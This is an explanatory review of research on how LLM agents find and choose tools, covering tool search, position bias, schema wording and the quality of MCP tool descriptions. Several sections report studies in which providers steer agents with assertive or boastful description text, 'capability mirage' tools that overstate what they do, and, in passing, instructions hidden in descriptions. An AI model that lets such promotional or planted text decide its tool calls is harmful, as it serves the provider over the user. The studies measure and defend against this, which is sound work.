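The results in the right-hand column are inflated because GPT-4o wrote the instruction, a sentence about what kind of tool to look for, based on the correct tools. With a real user, the correct tools aren't known before the search. Microsoft left the instructions out of its own test because generating them would take another call to a model.

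Shi and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to differences in wording between requests and tools. On ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, requests and their correct tools score 0.06, compared with 0.27 for MTEB, a standard collection of text-search tests. The benchmark is also somewhat too strict, because when two datasets contain tools that do the same job, only the tool from the request's own dataset counts as correct.

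Poor search led to fewer finished tasks. On ToolBench, an older test of tool use, GPT-3.5 completed 62% of one group of tasks when given a hand-picked set of tools, but 50.6% when an embedding model selected the tools. Completion rates rose after Shi and colleagues trained the search models on more than 200,000 examples of requests and tools. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the search ran only once, before the agent began. A current agent can search again if the first results are poor.

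Search has improved since then. Partee and colleagues report that Arcade's commercial system, which the company tuned for tool search, reached a completeness at 10 of 45.2%, against 28.8% for BM25 in the same test set-up. The system collects candidates with both BM25 and embeddings, then re-ranks them. Its score isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the same embedding model scored noticeably higher in Arcade's set-up than in the original one. Even so, the system found every tool needed in fewer than half of the searches.

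### Finding every tool a task needs

Searches are much less likely to find every tool a request needs when it needs several, a difference that average scores don't show. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, grouped the ToolRet requests by the number of tools they need. When a request needed one tool, five search methods ranked it in the top ten for 58% to 67% of requests. When a request needed four or more, they ranked all of them in the top ten for only 8% to 17%. Recall on requests for several tools stayed between 41% and 61%, so the methods often found some of the needed tools, but one missing tool can stop the whole task.

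Often the missing tool is one the user never mentions. When a customer asks for a refund, nothing in the request indicates that `adj_create` needs a charge number that only another tool returns. In the toolkits that Arcade designed itself, Partee and colleagues found that 504 of 1,181 tools need an identifier from an earlier call.

Zhang compared ways of dealing with this on two harder collections. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and its 345 requests each need between 2 and 12 of 456 API operations. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks over 257 tools from real MCP servers. The table shows how often each method had every required tool among its first 16 results:

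| Method | AppWorld | MCP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 13% |
| Embeddings (the better of two models) | 6% | 33% |
| A language model splits the request, then embeddings | 3% | 36% |
| A language model names a server, then a tool | 0% | 24% |
| A graph of which tools feed which others | 10% | 24% |
| Language models browse the apps step by step (AnyTool) | 30% | 40% |
| A search model trained on requests for the same tools (COLT) | 33% | 58% |

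The two methods at the bottom, COLT and AnyTool, do better, but COLT needs 75 to 90 example requests, each labelled with the right tools, and somebody has to produce these for the tools at hand. AnyTool needs no training, but it typically made more than 30 calls to a language model and took about five minutes for each request, which is too long for a customer waiting in a chat for an answer about order 4417.

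COLT and AnyTool also miss different tools. On AppWorld, 58% of the tools that COLT missed ranked between 17th and 50th, so a longer list of results would have included many of them. AnyTool usually found the operation the user had asked for but stopped before collecting the ones that supply its inputs. At the shop, it would find the refund tool but not the lookup that returns the charge number.

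To test whether completeness matters in practice, Zhang gave AppWorld's standard agent COLT's first 16 results for each of 60 tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks for which the set was complete, and on 2 of the other 39. Those 39 tasks might have been harder, so Zhang also ran them with the correct tools, and the agent succeeded on 26. Most of the failures therefore came from the search, although the agent failed a third of the 39 tasks even with the right tools.

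Partee and colleagues report much better results. In their sessions with Codex, the first search returned every tool the task required in 304 of 327 cases, or 93%. Several things made this easier. The search covered only 100 of the 8,200 tools in Arcade's catalogue. Arcade had trained its ranking models on examples of tasks and tools. The agent also broke the task into steps itself and could search for tools for all the steps in a single call.

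Having an agent write the search query has had mixed results. A user's own words can mislead a search. *Improving Tool Retrieval by Leveraging Large Language Models for Query Generation* (Kachuee, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who is bored after watching television all day and wants ideas. A plain search may well return tools for finding television programmes. But when Kachuee and colleagues had a small LLaMA model write the queries, results were mostly worse than with the user's own words. For tools outside the training data, recall at 5 fell from 75% to 72%. Recall rose to 79% only after they trained the model on which queries worked.

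Newer models are better at searching for tools, at least when a request spans several apps. Gaurav and colleagues give the example of a user who wants Twitter mentions ranked by priority in a Google spreadsheet. Searching with the whole request returned only Twitter tools. When the model wrote a separate query for each action, the search found tools for both services. In Zhang's analysis of ToolRet, splitting requests also helped modestly, raising completeness from 13% to 17% for those that need at least four tools.

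To split a task well, an agent needs some idea of which steps it will involve. In the sessions at Arcade, the first search failed to return the tool for 24 required calls. For 13 of these, no later search returned it either, and for 10, it appeared only when the agent searched for a step it had not mentioned before. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of the 24 misses to the ranking.

### Knowing that there is something to search for

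Tool search therefore adds a way to miss `adj_create`. An agent that sees every definition may still overlook it, but an agent with tool search must also suspect that a refund tool exists before it will look for one. The shop's developer might keep `cancel_order` loaded because customers often cancel orders, and leave `adj_create` to be found by search because duplicate charges are rare. The agent would then see a tool that seems to return money, and might not search for another.

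Developers try to prevent this problem by giving the agent instructions and hints. Microsoft advises builders to tell the agent to search before it concludes that a capability is missing. Anthropic recommends listing the kinds of tools available in the system prompt, and its development kit gives the agent a summary of them. OpenAI leaves tool names and descriptions visible, which also helps, but a vague description such as "adj_create: Creates adj record" is still a poor hint, even in a summary.

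Hints can also lead an agent to look for tools it doesn't need. This happened when Gaurav and colleagues listed the available apps in the system prompt. Asked for a table comparing project-management software, their agent loaded tools for Airtable and Coda, which store tables, although the user had not asked to save anything there. It also made needless searches for specialised tools to do general jobs, such as looking up company earnings, until the developers gave it a permanent web search tool. They eventually left the list of apps out.

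Amazon's Prime Video tried grouping tools into categories instead. Agentic AI Foundation's *100 Tools Down to 3* describes how an agent there starts with a single tool, `find_tools`, whose description lists the categories on the server. When the agent picks a category, the server replaces the current list of tools with the ones in that category. The agent always has a rough overview of what exists, but the engineers warn that it struggles to choose when categories overlap. For example, a refund could belong under payments, orders or customer service. The server also has to keep track of which category each agent is using, which it does with a session identifier. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that follows it can't work exactly this way.

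The simplest way to reduce the overhead of search is to search less. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list uses less input than search when there are fewer than about 25 to 28 tools. On short lookups in small collections, search increased the input by 22% because each search adds a turn. Compared with using the fixed list, Codex used about 28% less input on tasks where it searched once, but 32% more on tasks where it searched three times.

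Zhang points out that all 456 AppWorld operations come to about 65,000 tokens, which today's models can hold, so a developer could load everything and pay for it on each call. The shop could load far fewer, since its customer-service agent probably needs only a dozen of the 200 tools regularly. If the developer loads those, including the refund tool `adj_create`, and leaves the accounting and warehouse tools to search, the agent can see `adj_create` from the first message, whatever its description says.

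## How a model chooses among the tools it can see

Suppose the definition of `adj_create` is in the context window because the shop's developer loaded it or a search returned it. The model still has to write the tool's name for the refund to happen.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one of the more likely ones, usually with some randomness. The model chooses a tool in the same way, by writing the few tokens that spell its name. The arguments come after the name, so the model predicts them for a tool it has already named.

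### The probability of a name

If a name consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, its probability is a product:

P(name | x) = P(w₁ | x) · P(w₂ | x, w₁) · … · P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here x stands for everything in the context window, including the instructions, the conversation and every visible definition. Changing one definition can therefore shift the probabilities of all the tools, which is how a model can end up calling `cancel_order` instead of `adj_create` for a refund.

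Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, uses these probabilities to study wrong selections. A long name has more factors in its product, which puts it at a disadvantage, so Chen takes the average logarithm over the tokens of each candidate name c and converts the averages into shares that add up to 1:

s(c) = (1/n) · Σₖ ln P(wₖ | x, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

P(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(c′))

The denominator sums over all the candidates. With invented scores of −0.5 for `cancel_order` and −1.5 for `adj_create`, the shares are 73% and 27%.

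Chen tested whether models choose the wrong tool because they overlook the right one in a long prompt. The test measured attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens while it predicts the next one. Attention consists of numerical weights, which can be added up for each tool's definition. Three small models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B, each worked through 300 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a common test of tool calls. They named the wrong tool in 198 of 900 attempts. In 80% of these failures, the right tool's definition received more attention than any other, compared with 21% by chance.

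Chen then tried to repair the failures, first by editing the prompt and then by changing numbers inside the model:

| Change | Failures repaired | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|
| Put the right tool first in the list | 18% | 5% |
| List the right tool twice | 17% | 4% |
| Raise the output score of the right name | 59% | 0% |
| Raise the attention to the right definition | 91% | 3% |
| Push the model's internal state towards the right tool | 91% | 2% |

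Chen concludes that these models mostly identify the right tool but fail to produce its name. Every repair in the table requires knowing the right answer, so none can be used in practice. A version that doesn't require the answer picks whichever of the top three candidates the model attends to most, whenever the model is unsure. This raised the share of correct names from 78% to 90%, but forcing the model to start with a given name caused so many errors in the arguments that fewer complete calls were correct than when the model wrote freely. The method also made tool choice worse on simulated airline tasks with several steps.

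Chen moved and repeated definitions but didn't clarify them, so the results don't show that rewriting a description is useless. A vague description such as "Creates adj record" is still vague when repeated. The results also come from small open models, because the method needs a model's attention weights, which the companies behind the leading models don't release.

### Fields, descriptions and names

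For current commercial models, the best evidence comes from experiments that change one part of a tool's definition and count how often the model picks each tool. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five everyday tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order. In the main experiment, the model chose among two, three or five tools that could all do the task. Apart from a random two-letter suffix to tell them apart, the tools differed in only one of four things: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the input schema.

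Li and colleagues rotated the order of the tools and separated its effect from that of the wording with this model:

Pr(Y = i) = exp(β · xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β · xⱼ + γⱼ)

Y is the position of the chosen tool. xᵢ is 1 if the tool at position i has one version of the text and 0 if it has the other, so β measures the effect of the wording. γᵢ measures the effect of position i. If two tools have different versions and equally good positions, the odds of the model choosing the one with x = 1 over the other are e^β to 1. Among the statistically clear effects, the median size of β was 3.82 for schemas, or odds of about 46 to 1, and 1.48 for server names, or about 4 to 1.

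Small changes to a schema could decide which tool a model chose. When models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` cut its share of selections to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming the field `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%, although the word "receiver" never appeared in the requests. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because `recipient_id` implies an internal identifier, whereas the user had supplied an email address. Models also tended to choose tools with separate fields over tools that packed the same fields into one object. When filing a software issue, they chose the version with separate fields in at least 93% of trials.

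Models also chose tools more often when the descriptions explained the parameters or the results. Of 30 estimates, 21 showed a clear increase and none showed a clear decrease. Names had weaker and less consistent effects.

None of these preferences held when only one tool met an explicit requirement. When the user wanted to copy in a second recipient and only one email tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. In the refund case, too, a model may choose a tool despite its poor position if the definition clearly offers the needed function. `adj_create` offers `txn_ref`, `amt` and `rsn_cd`, while the customer has mentioned an order number and a duplicate charge. A model may avoid `txn_ref` for the same reason it avoids `recipient_id`.

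Developers at Arcade consider descriptions most important. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Tool Abstraction Problem*, the company found in more than 20,000 evaluations that description quality affects selection more than the tool's name does, and that rewriting descriptions alone cut errors roughly tenfold. The vendor's own figures are consistent with Li and colleagues' findings about names, but they don't compare descriptions with schemas. Any ranking of names, descriptions and schemas also depends on how drastic the edits are. For example, changing `to` to `recipient_id` changes what a tool appears to need, whereas a longer description may only confirm what the model had already inferred.

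### How uneven the choices are

When several tools can do a job equally well, a model without preferences would spread its calls evenly among them. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how far seven models depart from this. They grouped APIs from the RapidAPI marketplace into ten clusters, each containing five APIs that perform the same task, such as weather forecasting or translation. For each cluster they wrote 100 requests that any of the five could answer, and they ran each request five times so that every API was listed first once.

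For a cluster of K APIs, where Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to API i, the bias towards particular APIs is:

δ_API = ½ · Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

This is the share of calls that would have to move to another API to make the distribution even. If five refund APIs receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 0% of the calls, the differences from 20% add up to 80 points, and half of that is 40 points, or 0.4. Applying the same formula to list positions gives δ_pos, and the overall score is the average of the two.

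| Model | Bias towards APIs | Bias towards positions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

These scores are higher than they look. With five APIs and rotating lists, a model that always called the same API would score 0.8 for APIs and 0 for positions, which averages to 0.4. A model that always called the first tool would also score 0.4 overall.

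All seven models are from 2025 or earlier. Most favoured the same APIs, so a provider that one model ignores may do badly with the others too.

The best predictor of an API's share was how closely its description matched the requests in meaning, but the correlation was only 0.41 for Qwen3 and 0.33 for Gemini, and for GPT-4.1 mini it was too weak to distinguish from chance. No linear combination of the seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues recorded, which included description length and promotional words, explained even 40% of the variation. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs reversed their shares in some clusters and barely changed them in others. Replacing the descriptions and parameter explanations with random characters made the choices more uneven, so a model with little information relies on other habits rather than choosing at random.

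### The place in the list

One of these habits is to take the first tool. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly.

Position still affects which tool 2026 models choose. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini pairs of identical listings, and both picked the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. In a less controlled, exploratory test with neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite and picked the first tool only 21% of the time. A provider therefore can't rely on the same position working with every model.

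A tool's position matters most when the definitions give the model little else to choose by. When one tool in a pair didn't cover the region or language the task needed, GPT-5.4-nano always picked the other, regardless of its position. Position could matter a great deal for `adj_create`, whose description doesn't help the model choose.

Client software can cancel out this bias by shuffling the list. MCP's July 2026 revision calls for servers to keep the list in a fixed order, so without shuffling, one tool keeps its advantage. Shuffling before every request would probably lose the discount for repeated text, so a client might do better to shuffle once at the start of each conversation.

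### Familiar tools

Training also inclines models towards certain tools. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which six open models received 300 requests but no list of tools. Each model named a tool for each request ten times, and its most common answer made up, on average, 61% to 78% of the ten. The models evidently have favourites before they see any definitions, but this part of the test doesn't measure how often they choose a favourite over a better tool that is listed.

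Blankenstein and colleagues tried to create such a favourite by training Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-detection API. The API's share of calls in its cluster of five tools rose from 0.6% to 12.2% a third of the way through the training and ended at 12.8%. This added exposure made the model choose the API about twenty times as often, but still less than the 20% of the time that an even split would give.

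A payments company with years of tutorials and forum posts about it may therefore have an advantage over a new one. In Li and colleagues' experiments, however, common tool names had no consistent advantage over rarer ones, so copying a rival's tool names is unlikely to be enough.

### Wording that promotes a tool

Providers can change their tools' descriptions much faster than they can change a model's training data. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much providers can gain from such edits. They took 258 BFCL tasks that need a single tool and added a second tool that differed only in its description and a digit in its name. They ran each task with the two tools listed in both orders. For each tool, they measured the share of cases in which the model called it with correct arguments and made no incorrect call to it. The table shows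 the edited tool's share divided by the original's, so 1 means the edit made no difference.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| States that the tool is the most effective and "should be called whenever possible" | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| States that the tool is "actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Adds a usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Names Google as the developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
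| Claims more than 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Makes the text longer | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Uses a professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Combines several promotional edits | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Faghih and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten models, all from 2024 or 2025. The assertive sentence in the first row worked on all of them. It had the strongest effect on o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which used the edited tool correctly in 87.2% of cases and the original in none. Adding a usage example, the edit most likely to help someone use the tool properly, had a much smaller effect than the assertive sentence. The share of tasks in which the model used at least one tool correctly stayed roughly the same, as expected with identical tools, so the edits shifted calls from one tool to the other without harming the user.

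Wang's study shows that newer models also respond to praise. It compared pairs of tools in which one description had extra phrases that could not be checked, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share by 44 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 43 for GPT-5.4-mini. A verifiable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative. Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance but calls the results provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases. An exploratory test of five models, with cruder sales text, found an effect in the same direction, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded least.

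Blankenstein and colleagues found that promotional words predicted little, which seems to conflict with these results. But they counted such words in real descriptions that differed in many other ways, whereas the two experiments added blunt praise to one of two otherwise equivalent tools. Praise probably matters most when a model has little else to distinguish the tools.

### When praise beats fit

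Users lose out when a model chooses a promoted tool that can't do the job. Wang tested this with pairs of tools in which the praised one had a limit that made it unsuitable. When the limit concerned a region or a language, neither GPT-5.4-nano nor GPT-5.4-mini ever chose the unsuitable tool. When the limit was a number, praise raised how often GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 0% to 21%.

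The results varied widely with the task. Asked to handle a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool limited to 5 MB over one limited to 2 GB in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. For an email to 120 recipients, the rate of choosing a tool limited to three recipients rose from 0% without praise to 20% with it. Wang broke the results down by task only after seeing the data, and the breakdown covers just six applications with numeric limits. The harder cases often required the model to convert units or notice a small shortfall, so providers could help by stating limits in the units users are likely to mention.

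In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) looked for similar mistakes in longer tasks. They set up 12 working tools on five MCP servers and added "canaries", altered copies that each test for one kind of mistake. For example, one type returned old data, another required a password the agent didn't have, and a third, the "capability mirage", had a description that overstated what it could do. Eight models each attempted 120 tasks three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 8,640 runs.

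In the main condition, each task came with only the canaries chosen for it. On average, the share of tool calls made to canaries ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Llama, still averaged 17.8%. Across the six commercial models, agents called a capability mirage in 21.6% of the tasks that contained one, the next most effective type in 9.4%, and the other four types in less than 3%. When asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units`, which was described as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of `convert_units`.

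Whether this was a mistake is debatable. The agent couldn't see that the promise was false, and a more accurate converter would also have done the job. Anand and Chattaraj count it as an error because the task didn't need the extra power. Either way, the result shows how easily a false claim can attract calls. Less exaggerated wording helped a little, lowering the rate at which GPT-4.1 was misled by capability mirages from 57.9% to 49.2%.

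### Tools that get in each other's way

Tools can also cause trouble when every description is accurate. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when it has all of them. In its example, a team of agents with a web browser and a command line gains GitHub's MCP server, and must then choose among the three for every GitHub task. The three don't share state, so if one agent switches branches in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch. The team may then take extra steps to deal with an error that none of the tools would have caused alone.

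Microsoft also surveyed 1,470 MCP servers from two registries in 2025 and found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server. The name `search` appeared on 32 servers and `get_user` on 11. Many other names were almost the same, such as `web_search`, `websearch` and `search_web`. If an agent connects to two servers that have a tool with the same name, the name alone doesn't identify which tool to run. OpenAI's agent framework stops with an error in this case, while Claude Code avoids the clash by adding a prefix to each name. Microsoft recommends formal namespaces, a system of prefixes that would keep names from different servers distinct.

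A prefix only partly solves the shop's problem. If both of its payments companies offered a tool called `create_refund`, prefixes would let the software run the one the model picked. But to pick correctly, the model would still need the name of the company that took the payment for order 4417, which neither tool's definition could contain. The shop's own order lookup would have to return that name along with the charge.

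### What providers gain from writing for the model

A provider that charges for each call earns more when agents choose its tool more often. Website owners once filled their pages with words that raised their search rankings, and tool providers now have a similar reason to write for the model. Some of this writing helps everyone. For example, Arcade advises starting a description with a verb and stating the task the tool performs, which makes the description easier to understand. But adding praise is easier than improving the tool, and in Wang's tests praise worked at least as well as a checkable fact. A provider that plainly states what its tool does can therefore lose calls to a worse tool with a more boastful description.

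The gain may not last if every provider edits its descriptions. Faghih and colleagues compared a tool whose description included the assertive sentence with one whose description combined several promotional edits. Across the ten models, the two were chosen almost equally often, at 36.8% and 38.3%. If all providers made such edits, descriptions would be longer and market shares would stay much the same, except that providers who kept their text plain would lose share. Outright deception, such as hiding instructions in a description, goes further than any of these edits.

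However, there can be good reasons to pass over a tool. An agent that called `adj_create` based only on the description "Creates adj record" would be risking the shop's money on a guess. The models that avoided `recipient_id` when they had only an email address were making a sensible inference. Blankenstein and colleagues treat any uneven split between equivalent APIs as bias, but the model isn't told that the APIs are equivalent. If only one description makes clear that its API covers the request, choosing that API is reasonable. Rewarding clarity also gives providers a reason to explain their tools. An advantage that comes from praise, position or fame is unfair, because none of these shows that a tool is suitable.

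Several remedies aim to reduce that unfair part. Wang recommends that registries randomise the order of listings, keep sales text away from agents and put limits in separate structured fields. With separate fields and no sales text, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in 88% of the trials with numeric limits, up from 49% when the limit was written in prose alongside praise. Most of the gain came from removing the praise, since nano chose the capable tool in 84% of trials when the limit was in prose without praise. Warning agents in their instructions that some tools came from commercial partners worked less well, and clearly affected only Claude among five models.

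Blankenstein and colleagues tested a different approach. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can do the job, and the software picks one of them at random. This lowered the overall bias score from 0.38 to 0.09. Almost every tool the small model listed was suitable, but it left out 11% of the suitable tools overall, and 23% when only two of the eight candidates could do the job. A small model that can't tell what "Creates adj record" means would presumably leave out `adj_create` too.

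Random choice also gives a slow or unreliable provider as many calls as a good one. Faghih and colleagues prefer giving agents a record of how each tool has performed for others, collected by a trusted third party or through a shared protocol, but they didn't build or test such a system. Some tools also look interchangeable but aren't. An agent choosing randomly between the shop's two payments companies would pick the wrong one half the time.

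## How well tools are described and what better descriptions change

"Creates adj record" is invented, but many real descriptions are just as short. PayPal's official MCP server offered a tool called `create_invoice` with the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." This example comes from one of two February 2026 studies that examined tool descriptions in bulk and then measured the effects of better ones. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 856 tools from 103 servers. Wang and colleagues collected 10,831 servers and compared the tool descriptions with the code. Both studies call a recurring defect in a description a "smell", the word programmers use for signs of trouble in code.

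### What a good description contains

Hasan and colleagues first worked out what a description should contain, using Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, such as tutorials, blog posts and research papers. They settled on six components:

- *Purpose*: what the tool does.
- *Guidelines*: when to use it and how.
- *Limitations*: what it can't do and where it may fail.
- *Parameter explanation*: what each input means, beyond its type.
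- *Length and completeness*: at least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool.
- *Examples*: one or more samples of correct use.

Three small models, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B, scored every description from 1 to 5 on each component. An average below 3 counted as a smell. For example, the tool `airbnb_search` scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, an average of 2.7, so its purpose counted as unclear.

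| Smell | Share of the 856 tools |
|---|---|
| Unstated limitations | 89.8% |
| Missing usage guidelines | 89.3% |
| Opaque parameters | 84.3% |
| Underspecified or incomplete | 79.1% |
| Missing or poor examples | 77.9% |
| Unclear purpose | 56.0% |

Almost all the tools (97.1%) had at least one smell in their descriptions. Servers run by companies such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft showed no statistically significant differences from those run by volunteers.

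A tool counts toward the 97.1% if a single component of its description is weak, and simple tools may not need every component, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all tools are unusable. Hasan and colleagues give `read_mail`, described as "Retrieves the content of a specific email", as an example of low quality, although most models could probably guess how to use it. The 56% with an unclear purpose is more worrying, because a model that can't tell what a tool does has little reason to call it. But this figure also includes borderline cases such as `airbnb_search`.

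### Comparing descriptions with code

The three scoring models saw no code, so a clear but false description would have passed. Wang and colleagues had the servers' code, so they could catch some false descriptions. They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the problems it found in each pair of description and code and to group similar ones. This produced 18 kinds of defect, which they sorted into four dimensions. The table shows the most frequent kinds.

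| Dimension | What it requires | Most frequent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The text matches the code | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137) |
| Functionality | The text makes clear what the tool does and when to call it | Repeated tool names (7,894), confusing description of the function (3,572), no trigger conditions (2,972) |
| Completeness | The text covers inputs, results and side effects | No description of return values (3,093), no description of a parameter (1,285) |
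| Conciseness | The text has no needless detail | Irrelevant details (2,904) |

A trigger condition is a statement of when an agent should call the tool. `adj_create` has none.

Repeated names are the most common problem in the table, affecting about 73% of the collection, but they are probably the least serious because they only matter when one agent uses two servers that share a name. Wrong parameter meanings are worse because an agent can't see that an explanation is false, whereas it can see that one is missing and may look for more information.

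These counts are hard to turn into reliable rates. Wang and colleagues label the same counts sometimes as servers and sometimes as tools, and their counts for each method of registering tools add up to 8,434 servers, not 10,831. The counts also depend on how well a small model reads code. The servers date from March 2025, when MCP was only a few months old, and descriptions may have improved since, though Hasan and colleagues still found most of the descriptions they collected in August 2025 deficient.

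### What a clearer description does for a tool's chances

Wang and colleagues then tested whether these defects affect which tool a model chooses. For each of ten server types, they had a language model write versions of the description that did well or badly on one dimension, while the code stayed the same. They sent gpt-4o-mini 100 requests for each type, each in a new session. Each tool had a random identifier instead of a name, so that only the description could influence the choice.

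| Dimension | Chosen when done well | Chosen when done badly |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% |

These shares all look low, probably because the eight versions competed with one another. The percentages add up to 89%, which would fit the model choosing among all eight and sometimes picking none. If so, an even split would give each version 12.5%. Compared with that, a clear statement of function noticeably raises a tool's chance of being chosen, and an unclear one halves it.

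The effect also depended on how detailed the request was, from "Read file." to requests that gave a full path and a reason. For the shortest requests, a clear statement of function added 14.2 percentage points and completeness added only 3.6. For the most detailed, they added 9.5 and 8.3 points. A customer who only writes "refund please" gives the model little to match against a list of parameters, so the model has to rely mostly on the statement of what the tool does.

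The accuracy result is odd, because the model couldn't check whether a description was true. The accurate versions may have done better because they were more specific. If so, a specific but false description might have done just as well.

The second experiment was closer to a real market. Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five existing servers that do the same job, such as managing files or calendars, and rewrote one server's description in each group to meet their standard. The model chose the server with the rewritten description for 72% of requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The improved descriptions were about as long as the originals, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result.

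Both experiments used only gpt-4o-mini, a 2024 model, and newer models may infer more from a poor description. Replacing the names with random identifiers isolates the effect of the description, but it may also exaggerate that effect by removing a clue that agents normally have. The four rivals also kept their old descriptions. As with persuasive edits, much of the advantage would probably disappear if all five providers improved theirs.

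### What rewriting does for whole tasks

Hasan and colleagues tested whether agents finish more tasks when every tool description is improved. They used MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools and 231 tasks in six areas, from financial analysis to web search. A task counts as a success only if its outcome passes every automated check.

GPT-4.1 mini first rewrote the descriptions. Because a model might invent examples and limitations, the researchers also ran the tools, sending each one at least one request that should work and one that should fail. GPT-4.1 mini then used the logs to write the final descriptions. Median quality scores, which had been between 1 and 2, rose to nearly 5.

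Four models attempted the tasks with the new descriptions:

| Model | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

The median gain in success from richer descriptions was 5.85 percentage points, but the median increase in steps was 67.46%, and each extra step costs money and takes time. Hasan and colleagues suggest that richer descriptions make agents explore more. In one map task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of the 11 checks instead of 8, which still counted as a failure.

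The increase in steps may not be due to the better descriptions. For GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, the "before" figures come from the original MCP-Universe study, so other differences between the two sets of runs, such as Hasan and colleagues' switch to a different web search server, may have contributed. Hasan and colleagues ran both the original and the improved descriptions themselves only for Qwen3-Next, whose success rose by 5.6 points while its average number of steps fell. However, because this model has a small context window, its improved descriptions were shorter and covered only purpose, guidelines and limitations.

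Hasan and colleagues also report that rewriting made results worse in 16.67% of cases, or 4 of the 24 combinations of model and area, while 13 improved. The percentages imply that three of the four declines were of just one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5's successful web searches fell from 15 to 10 out of 55, but this is one of the comparisons affected by the new search server. The evidence that full rewriting does harm is therefore weak, though rewriting clearly doesn't help everywhere. The gains were largest in finance, where all four models improved by 15 points or more.

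In tests with personal apps, *MCP-Persona* (2026) also found that agents got better results when skills, or packages of instructions, explained the tools and their parameters more fully. It compared popular skills for the workplace app Lark and the social network Rednote with more detailed versions. The size of the improvement varied with the model.

### Which components to keep

A longer description uses more of the context window, so Hasan and colleagues tested which components are worth keeping. They picked five combinations of model and area, three where full rewriting had improved results and two where it had worsened them, and repeated the tasks with some components removed, a test called an ablation. The "length and completeness" component has no text of its own to remove, so they varied the other five. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

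| Area and model | Original | All five | Without examples | Purpose and guidelines | Purpose and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-4.1 | 40.0% | 57.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Location, GPT-4.1 | 8.9% | 31.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3.0% | 18.2% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | 26.3% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 15.8% | 26.3% |
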